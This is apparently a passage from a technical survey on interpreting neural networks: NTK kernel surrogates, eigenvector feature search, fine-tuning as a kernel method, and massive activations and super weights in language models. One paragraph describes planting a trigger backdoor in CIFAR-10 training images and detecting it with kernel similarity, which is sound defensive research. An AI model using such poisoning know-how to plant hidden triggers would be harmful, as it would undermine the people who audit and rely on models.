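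Suppose three training images have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to a new image and coefficients of 2, −1 and 1, and the model's bias is 0.3. With the bias split equally among them, their attributions are 1.9, −0.4 and 0.2, which sum to the score of 1.7. But deleting the first image from the training set would not necessarily lower the score by 1.9, because the other coefficients would change and a network trained without that image would have a different kernel.

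### How closely the surrogates matched

To measure agreement, Engel and colleagues recorded the probability that the network and the surrogate each gave to the correct class of each test input. They then checked whether the two models ranked pairs of inputs in the same order by this probability. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a $\tau$ of 0.78 means that the two models ranked 89 percent of pairs in the same order.

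With the trace NTK, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 over eight combinations of network and dataset, including small image classifiers, larger residual networks and the language model BERT. The surrogates' accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below the networks'. Other kernels gave less consistent results:

| Kernel | What it compares | $\tau$, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | $\tau$, BERT on judging grammar |
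|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | Gradients for each class | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Trace NTK without normalization | The same, keeping gradient size | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Projected trace NTK | Gradients compressed at random | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | Compressed gradient of the summed class scores | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Embedding kernel | Activations in several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Conjugate kernel | Activations in the last hidden layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

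Compression makes the method practical. The full trace NTK took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18, while the projected version took about one.

A $\tau$ of 0.7 should be read against a baseline, because two unrelated classifiers can agree just by being accurate. Engel and colleagues consider two independent, highly accurate models of a balanced two-class problem, with outputs clustered near 0 and 1. The models order nearly every pair from different classes the same way but agree only at chance on pairs from the same class, which gives a $\tau$ of about 0.5. This is only a rough baseline for the published figures, which are computed by ranking the probability of the correct class. Comparing two networks trained from different seeds could give a better one.

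The surrogates also matched the network less closely when Engel and colleagues fitted them to the network's outputs instead of the true labels. For the trace NTK, $\tau$ fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT. Engel and colleagues speculate that using the original labels gives the surrogate and the network the same optimization problem. If so, some of the agreement comes from solving the same task and not from the kernel's similarity to the network.

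### Matching outputs without matching the mechanism

This correlation tests only one of the five properties an auditor might want to preserve, individual predictions, and it tests only their order. If a network gives three inputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a surrogate that gives 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 has a perfect $\tau$ of 1. Engel and colleagues can correct for the difference in values by fitting a curve that converts one set of outputs into the other. Average accuracy needs a separate comparison, and the correlation does not test internal representations or the effects of ablation.

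The surrogate has no neurons to ablate. An auditor could omit one neuron's weights from the sum that defines the kernel, but the resulting kernel would describe training with those weights frozen, not the network without that neuron.

Two surrogates can also agree with a network equally well but explain its decisions differently. On ResNet18, the trace NTK and the embedding kernel had almost the same $\tau$. Yet when Engel and colleagues looked at the training images most similar to a test image under each kernel, the trace NTK tended to pick images with related content, while the embedding kernel responded to background pixels. An auditor checking whether the network relied on backgrounds could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the kernel used.

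The choice of kernel can also affect whether a prediction seems to depend on a few examples or on many. Engel and colleagues found that no small group of training images dominated any attribution they examined with the trace NTK, so they warn that showing only the top few images can mislead. They believe the normalization in their kernel spreads attribution across many images.

The trace NTK worked very well for a narrower purpose, tracing a planted trigger. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to one target class. They then flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the trace NTK, this method caught every triggered test image with almost no false alarms. With the conjugate kernel, it caught only about half, and nearly all the flags were false. The test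 required knowing which training images were poisoned and having triggered images to examine, which an auditor looking for an unknown rare behaviour would lack.

The trace-NTK surrogate's $\tau$ on the same network was only 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on triggered ones. In another experiment, kernel classifiers built from networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7 were much more vulnerable than the networks to small input changes meant to cause errors. A surrogate that matches a network on ordinary test data may therefore behave differently on inputs designed to cause errors.

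### Looking for features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Researchers can also use the kernel to look for features. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input in a dataset, as a feature does. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) asks whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features already known from other evidence.

The first test was addition modulo 29 in a two-layer network with 512 neurons with squared activations. The kernel had two blocks of 56 large eigenvalues each. The first block matched Fourier waves in each of the two inputs. Its overlap with the waves in the first input was 27.5 out of 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The second block matched waves in the sum and the difference of the inputs, with an overlap of 26.5 out of 28 for the sum.

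Only the second block developed through learning, whereas the first was present at initialization because the network receives each number as a one-hot vector. The first layer's part of the kernel contains the factor $x\cdot x'$, which is zero unless two inputs share a number, as $(3,6)$ and $(3,2)$ do. All numbers are equivalent at initialization, so the kernel's eigenvectors are approximately waves. The second block's match with the sum rose during training, fastest at about the time the network began to generalize.

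This match does not show that the network computes with waves, because the 28 waves in a number modulo 29 can be combined to form any function of that number that averages to zero. An overlap with all 28 shows that the kernel depends on the sum, but not how the network represents the sum.

A one-layer transformer gave more specific evidence. Such transformers use only a few of the 14 possible frequencies, and which ones they use depends on the random seed. The transformer in the run Lin analysed used two, and the leading eigenvectors in several groups of weights matched waves at those two frequencies, with overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4.

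Lin then studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. The features were grammatical properties of the next word the model predicted, such as whether it was a noun. The score was the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best kernel eigenvector scored higher than the best principal component of the model's activations on 13 of 14 properties.

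| Property of the predicted word | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The improvement is consistent but often small, and Lin describes all these results as correlational. Nobody has yet shown that changing a model along one of these directions changes its behaviour as the feature's name suggests.

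Rare features are likely to be missing from the leading eigenvectors. If a feature adds $s$ to the kernel for every pair of inputs that share it, and $m$ inputs have it, it contributes an eigenvalue of about $ms$. A feature in 512 of the 1,024 passages would then have an eigenvalue 256 times that of an equally strong feature in two passages. Greenspan and colleagues say one possible way to coarse-grain a network is to keep only the top kernel eigenvectors. An auditor using this method to study rare outputs would have to build a dataset in which they are common, or the cutoff would discard the features that produce those outputs.

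### Fine-tuning as a kernel method

A fixed kernel is more likely to describe fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained features. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour only if the change in the output is close to linear in the change in the weights and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning.

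They also prove that fine-tuning can behave this way in very wide models if a suitable prompt turns the task into one the pretrained model can already nearly solve. For example, adding "This is" and a blank to a film review lets the model fill in "great" or "terrible". The model's errors then start small, so fine-tuning hardly has to change the weights.

Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 examples per label. The kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight. With 16 examples per label, the kernel reached 88.3 percent accuracy on film-review sentiment, compared with 89.0 percent for fine-tuning. On classifying questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel reached 56.0 percent and fine-tuning 80.3 percent.

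The thresholds behind the count of eight were loose, and Malladi and colleagues say they set them by hand. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which would be too little for many audits. Kernel entries could change by nearly twice their original size on average and still count as fixed.

Developers can also keep fine-tuning closer to linear by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026). On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearization from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 79.6 percent. A penalty five times as strong reduced the divergence to 0.11, but accuracy fell to 74.6 percent.

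Some later studies directly compare the kernels before and after fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two and uses the initial kernel to choose training data. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) makes similar measurements on LLaMA 3-8B but treats the kernel as a design aid, because it changes early in fine-tuning by an amount that depends on the task.

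The kernels before and after fine-tuning can have high cosine similarity even when fine-tuning has added a new feature. Suppose every entry of the initial kernel is 1, so that it treats all inputs alike. Fine-tuning then adds 0.14 to the entries for pairs of inputs in the same group and subtracts 0.14 for pairs in different groups, where the two groups are of equal size. The cosine similarity between the two kernels is still 0.99, but a model using the initial kernel could not have learned to tell the groups apart.

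The type of fine-tuning also matters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) linearized publicly released language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters around the models they were fine-tuned from. The divergence from the linearized model was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. A divergence of 12.7 means that the fine-tuned model's typical next token is over 300,000 times less likely under the linearized model.

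The models differed in their starting points and training data, so this was not a controlled comparison. A small divergence is also convincing only if the starting model does much worse. If reinforcement learning barely changes most token probabilities, predicting no change would give a small divergence too.

The difference matters for theories of safety training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how supervised fine-tuning changes a model's alignment, and assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable. Experiments support this assumption only for limited amounts of training. Nguyen and colleagues found much larger kernel changes after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

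Reinforcement learning can also take a model out of the linear regime. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. Meanwhile, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, but got worse at easier ones. A kernel computed before fine-tuning may therefore be least reliable when the model has gained a new ability, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation.

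## Outlier neurons and activations in trained language models

Some language models rely on very few of their parts. Setting four activations to zero can leave a model with seven billion parameters unable to predict text, and in one model zeroing a single weight is enough. A theory that averages over a layer would predict almost no effect from changes this small. A kernel fitted to a trained network cannot reveal this reliance either, because it has no neurons to switch off.

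### Neurons, coordinates and weights

A transformer's residual stream holds a list of $d$ numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each place in the list is called a coordinate, or channel. A feed-forward block takes this list as input, computes the activations of several thousand neurons, and adds weighted sums of these activations back to the list. Each weight in the block's output matrix sets how strongly one neuron affects one coordinate. An outlier can be a neuron, a coordinate or a weight, and removing each is a different experiment.

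In designs such as Llama, one can apply the same rotation to all the residual streams, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Neurons can't generally be rotated this way. A rotation can turn a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 residual-stream coordinates into values of about 16 in all of them. The number of outlier coordinates therefore depends on the axes that training produced, but the effect of removing the whole direction does not.

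*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as the value of one coordinate at one token whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The effective number of values contributing to the sum of squares was about 2, out of roughly 40,000.

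An outlier feature, by contrast, is a coordinate with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were coordinates with massive activations.

### How a massive activation forms

Massive activations usually appear abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models. Neurons in these blocks multiply two weighted sums of the input. In the neurons responsible, the two sets of weights are nearly parallel, so the block roughly squares the input's component along one direction:

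$$\text{change in coordinate } k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the token's vector after normalization rescales it to length $\sqrt d$. The affected coordinates spike together because they have nearly the same unit vector $s$, and their $\lambda_k$ values are unusually large. With $d=4{,}096$, the squared component of $\tilde h$ along $s$ is about 1 for a token pointing in a random direction and 4,096 for one pointing exactly along $s$.

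The first token reliably reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues probed, over 98 percent of vocabulary items produced a massive activation when placed first. Later blocks add values at least hundreds of times smaller to the same coordinates, so the massive activation persists until a block near the end cancels it with a value of the opposite sign.

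Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar origin in Qwen3-4B. The normalization step before one of the model's feed-forward blocks amplifies the first token more than the others, and the block then amplifies it much further. Squaring is not essential, however, since large values still developed when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with purely linear feed-forward blocks, although they grew more gradually and stayed smaller.

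When a few massive activations dominate a token's activation vector, normalization shrinks the other coordinates. The next attention block then receives almost identical inputs from different tokens with massive activations. Many heads direct most of their attention to such a token regardless of its meaning, a pattern called an attention sink.

### Zeroing them and fixing them at their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Setting four of these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent. Zeroing an equal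 number of median-sized values did no harm.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
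| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Fixing the values at their means did almost no harm throughout, but the effect of setting them to zero ranged from nothing to total collapse. An auditor therefore cannot infer a coordinate's importance from its size. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where the values rise and fall abruptly.

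Massive activations may matter for adversarial robustness as well as average performance. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, reported that zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M cut accuracy from 41 to 21 percent, while zeroing six random ones left it at about 41. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four reduced the share of predictions that survived an adversarial disturbance to the input from 59 to 2 percent. They argue that a large constant input pushes neurons away from the thresholds at which they switch on or off, so small disturbances cannot flip them.

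### A population plus a constant

The two ablations remove different things. Write a massive coordinate's value on text $x$ as

$$h_k(x)=c_k+\xi_k(x),$$

where $c_k$ is its mean and $\xi_k$ its variation. Fixing the value at its mean removes only $\xi_k$, whereas zeroing it also removes $c_k$. For the largest coordinate in LLaMA2-7B, $c_k$ was about 2,557 and the standard deviation of $\xi_k$ was 141, or 5.5 percent. The models in the table do not need that variation to predict text, although several need the constant.

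A population theory could therefore still apply if it included a constant term. It would treat the ordinary coordinates as samples and include the constants in the input to every later layer. Such a theory could predict that fixing the outliers at their mean values is harmless. In principle, it could also predict the collapse, since it would specify how the population behaves without the constant. Nobody has yet derived such a theory for one of these models.

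A theory that treats all coordinates as interchangeable implies that zeroing any four values out of 40,000 has almost no effect. That holds for typical values but is badly wrong for the four massive ones in the ablation.

The choice of ablation also matters to an auditor who isn't testing a theory. Replacing values with their means is a standard way to rank components, but it would put these coordinates near the bottom because it ranks them by how much information they carry that varies with the text. Zeroing would put them at the top in Mistral-7B, because the model needs them to function.

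The constants' locations have to come from the trained weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed in random seed. The three leading coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Within each run, the leading coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A limit that averages over seeds might predict that a few coordinates will dominate, but not which ones.

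The winners can also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

### Growth during training

Massive activations are absent at initialization and develop during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks the ratio of the largest activation value to the median in nine Pythia models. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. It was typically still rising in middle layers when training stopped, but in the first and last few layers it tended to peak early and then decline.

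That ratio can rise even while the outlier shrinks, if the median shrinks faster, as McClendon and colleagues observed in a 51-million-parameter model. They found a more direct sign of concentration in Pythia-410m, where the three largest coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55 to 99 percent between steps 16,000 and 143,000. Treating that token's coordinates as one population would have become less accurate during training.

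Weight decay limits the growth. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the peak size $m$ scaled roughly as $1/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay. This fits a simple balance. If the optimizer's push to grow weakens as $b/m$, for some constant $b$, while decay pulls back with strength $\lambda m$, growth stops at

$$\frac bm=\lambda m,\qquad m=\sqrt{\frac b\lambda}.$$

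Quadrupling weight decay would then halve the peak. Consistent with this direction, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that turning weight decay off in Llama-style models with seven billion parameters raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

These results pose a problem for limits that fix the training time and then widen the network, because a description that is accurate at step 16,000 could miss the outliers that dominate by step 143,000.

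### Changing the architecture or the optimizer

Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that massive activations depend on a language model's design, so a theory need not derive them from the task alone. Adding a normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate reduced the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks remained in both cases, so the models could still single out a token without a very large activation.

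*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested a different change, which was to give the output its own stream. If outliers arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate computations and the answer, separating the two should make outliers unnecessary. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters whose blocks used one stream for intermediate computations and could only add to a second, which was used for the prediction.

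Outliers appeared in the output channel at both sizes. At 290 million parameters, the coordinate with the largest average size was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer. On the first token, it was 3.4 times its average size over all tokens, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to the output channel raised this ratio to 4.7.

Vemula concludes that outliers probably serve a function and that the model rebuilds them wherever its answer is read out. The evidence for this is limited. The output channel receives copies of the working stream through a map that starts as the identity, and the outlier sat on the same coordinate in both, so the model may have just copied it. Vemula did not report the effect of removing the outlier. Normalizing queries and keys in an ordinary transformer reduced the ratio to 6.8 with no clear loss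 in performance.

By contrast, a model trained with a different optimizer did not develop the usual outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports similar evidence from a smaller model, in which a lower learning rate, a larger stabilizing constant in Adam, and the optimizer SOAP each slowed the growth of heavy tails in the activations.

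The two findings are compatible. Vemula found that a separate output channel was not enough to prevent outliers with the one optimizer he used for every design, and Park and colleagues found that another optimizer can prevent them. Because Vemula tested only one optimizer, his experiment could not show that every transformer needs outlier coordinates.

Both could be true of the same underlying function. An optimizer that favours no particular axes could spread a constant direction over thousands of coordinates, leaving none of them large. An auditor would then find no outlier coordinates but could still break the model by removing the direction. Testing this would require looking for such a direction in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and removing it.

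### One channel or one weight

The training objective can matter as much as the optimizer. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found one channel that stayed large at every token through the first half of the model's layers. Removing it cut accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83 percent to zero and made the model repeat words endlessly. Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture, reduced accuracy from 83 to 79 percent.

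The small loss in Llama-3.1-8B does not show that Llama models can work without their outliers, because Conzelmann and colleagues removed only one channel. When Owen and colleagues zeroed all the massive activations at one layer, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B collapsed. The LLaDA result also leaves open whether the channel carries information. Its discoverers think the channel resembles a constant, and fixing it at its mean would test this.

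A trained language model can depend heavily on a single weight. Yu and colleagues introduced the term super weight for a parameter whose removal increases perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B made perplexity infinite and reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 80 to 26 percent, about chance. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951.

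Super weights are closely related to massive activations. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the output matrices of feed-forward blocks by looking for spikes in activation. One large weight there can turn an active neuron's output into a huge value in one coordinate, which the residual stream carries forward. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried.

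They also zeroed the two largest output weights in five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, with practically no effect. Sorting weights by size is therefore an unreliable way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet removing the Qwen weights was harmless. The five models may still have super weights, because they chose which weights to zero by size and not by the spikes those weights cause.

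### Neurons for rare tokens

A constant term would not fully describe neurons whose effect varies with the text. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) fixed each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-410M at its mean and measured how much the loss changed on words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. About 1.7 percent of neurons, or roughly 70 out of 4,096, formed a plateau of high influence. The influence of the next 10 percent or so followed a power law, and that of the remaining 87 percent fell off quickly.

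Fixing these neurons at their mean activations still affects the model, so their variation carries information. They also tend to be active together, so removing them one at a time may understate their combined effect.

The average loss could almost entirely hide the role of outlier neurons. Suppose removing a group of them raises the loss by 2 on one in a thousand tokens. The average loss then rises by only 0.002, which is less than a tenth of a percent if it started at 3, but the model gives those tokens about one-seventh of their former probability. A theory that ignored the group would match the average loss but fail on those tokens, and its estimate of the probability of a rare output could be badly wrong.

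A population theory could include a small group of neurons in its distribution if the group's share of the layer stayed constant as the layer widened. At a constant 1.7 percent, for example, a layer ten times as wide would have about 700 of these neurons. Liu and colleagues report that the three-part pattern persists across model scales, but this does not establish that the share stays constant with width.

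### Whether widening dilutes the outliers

The deciding measurement is a width sweep. At each width, researchers count the neurons or coordinates that account for most of the damage from ablation and record how much of that damage comes from the largest contributor.

If the number of outliers grows in proportion to width and each one's share shrinks, they are an ordinary part of the population. A heavy-tailed population can also have a limit, though convergence is slower. Suppose contributions are positive and the chance that one exceeds $t$ is $t^{-1.5}$ for $t$ above 1. The average contribution is 3, and the largest of $N$ is typically about $N^{2/3}$, so its share of the total is about

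$$\frac{N^{2/3}}{3N}=\frac1{3N^{1/3}}.$$

The largest neuron's share is 3.3 percent for 1,000 neurons and 0.33 percent for a million. Widening the layer a thousandfold reduces the share only tenfold, but it still goes to zero. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) warns of slow convergence for this reason when a nonlinearity grows faster than its input, as the squaring in feed-forward blocks does.

If two coordinates remain indispensable at every width, their effect does not average out, and normalization makes this possible. When one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the length of a token's activation vector, its normalized value is about $\sqrt d$. A typical weight in the next layer has size $1/\sqrt d$, so at any width $d$ the coordinate contributes about 1 to each neuron's input, as much as all $d$ coordinates together contribute for an ordinary token. An infinite-width limit could still describe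 such a model, but it would have to track those coordinates individually, along with the distribution of the others.

No published study appears to have made this measurement in language models. The available comparisons change other things along with width:

- LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B each have two massive coordinates, although the larger model is a quarter wider. It is also deeper, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.
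- The Pythia ratios rise steeply with model size, but the larger models are deeper as well as wider, and a ratio of sizes is not a share of an ablation's effect.
- *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) counted outlier coordinates under several definitions and found no clear trend. With the usual threshold, its fully trained models had none.

The nearest controlled evidence comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who varied the size or number of attention heads and left the rest of the design unchanged. Raising the head dimension from 8 to 128 increased the largest activation from 291 to 3,818, and raising the number of heads from 8 to 32 increased it from 1,253 to 3,818. They did not widen the residual stream or measure how much zeroing the outliers would harm the model at each size.
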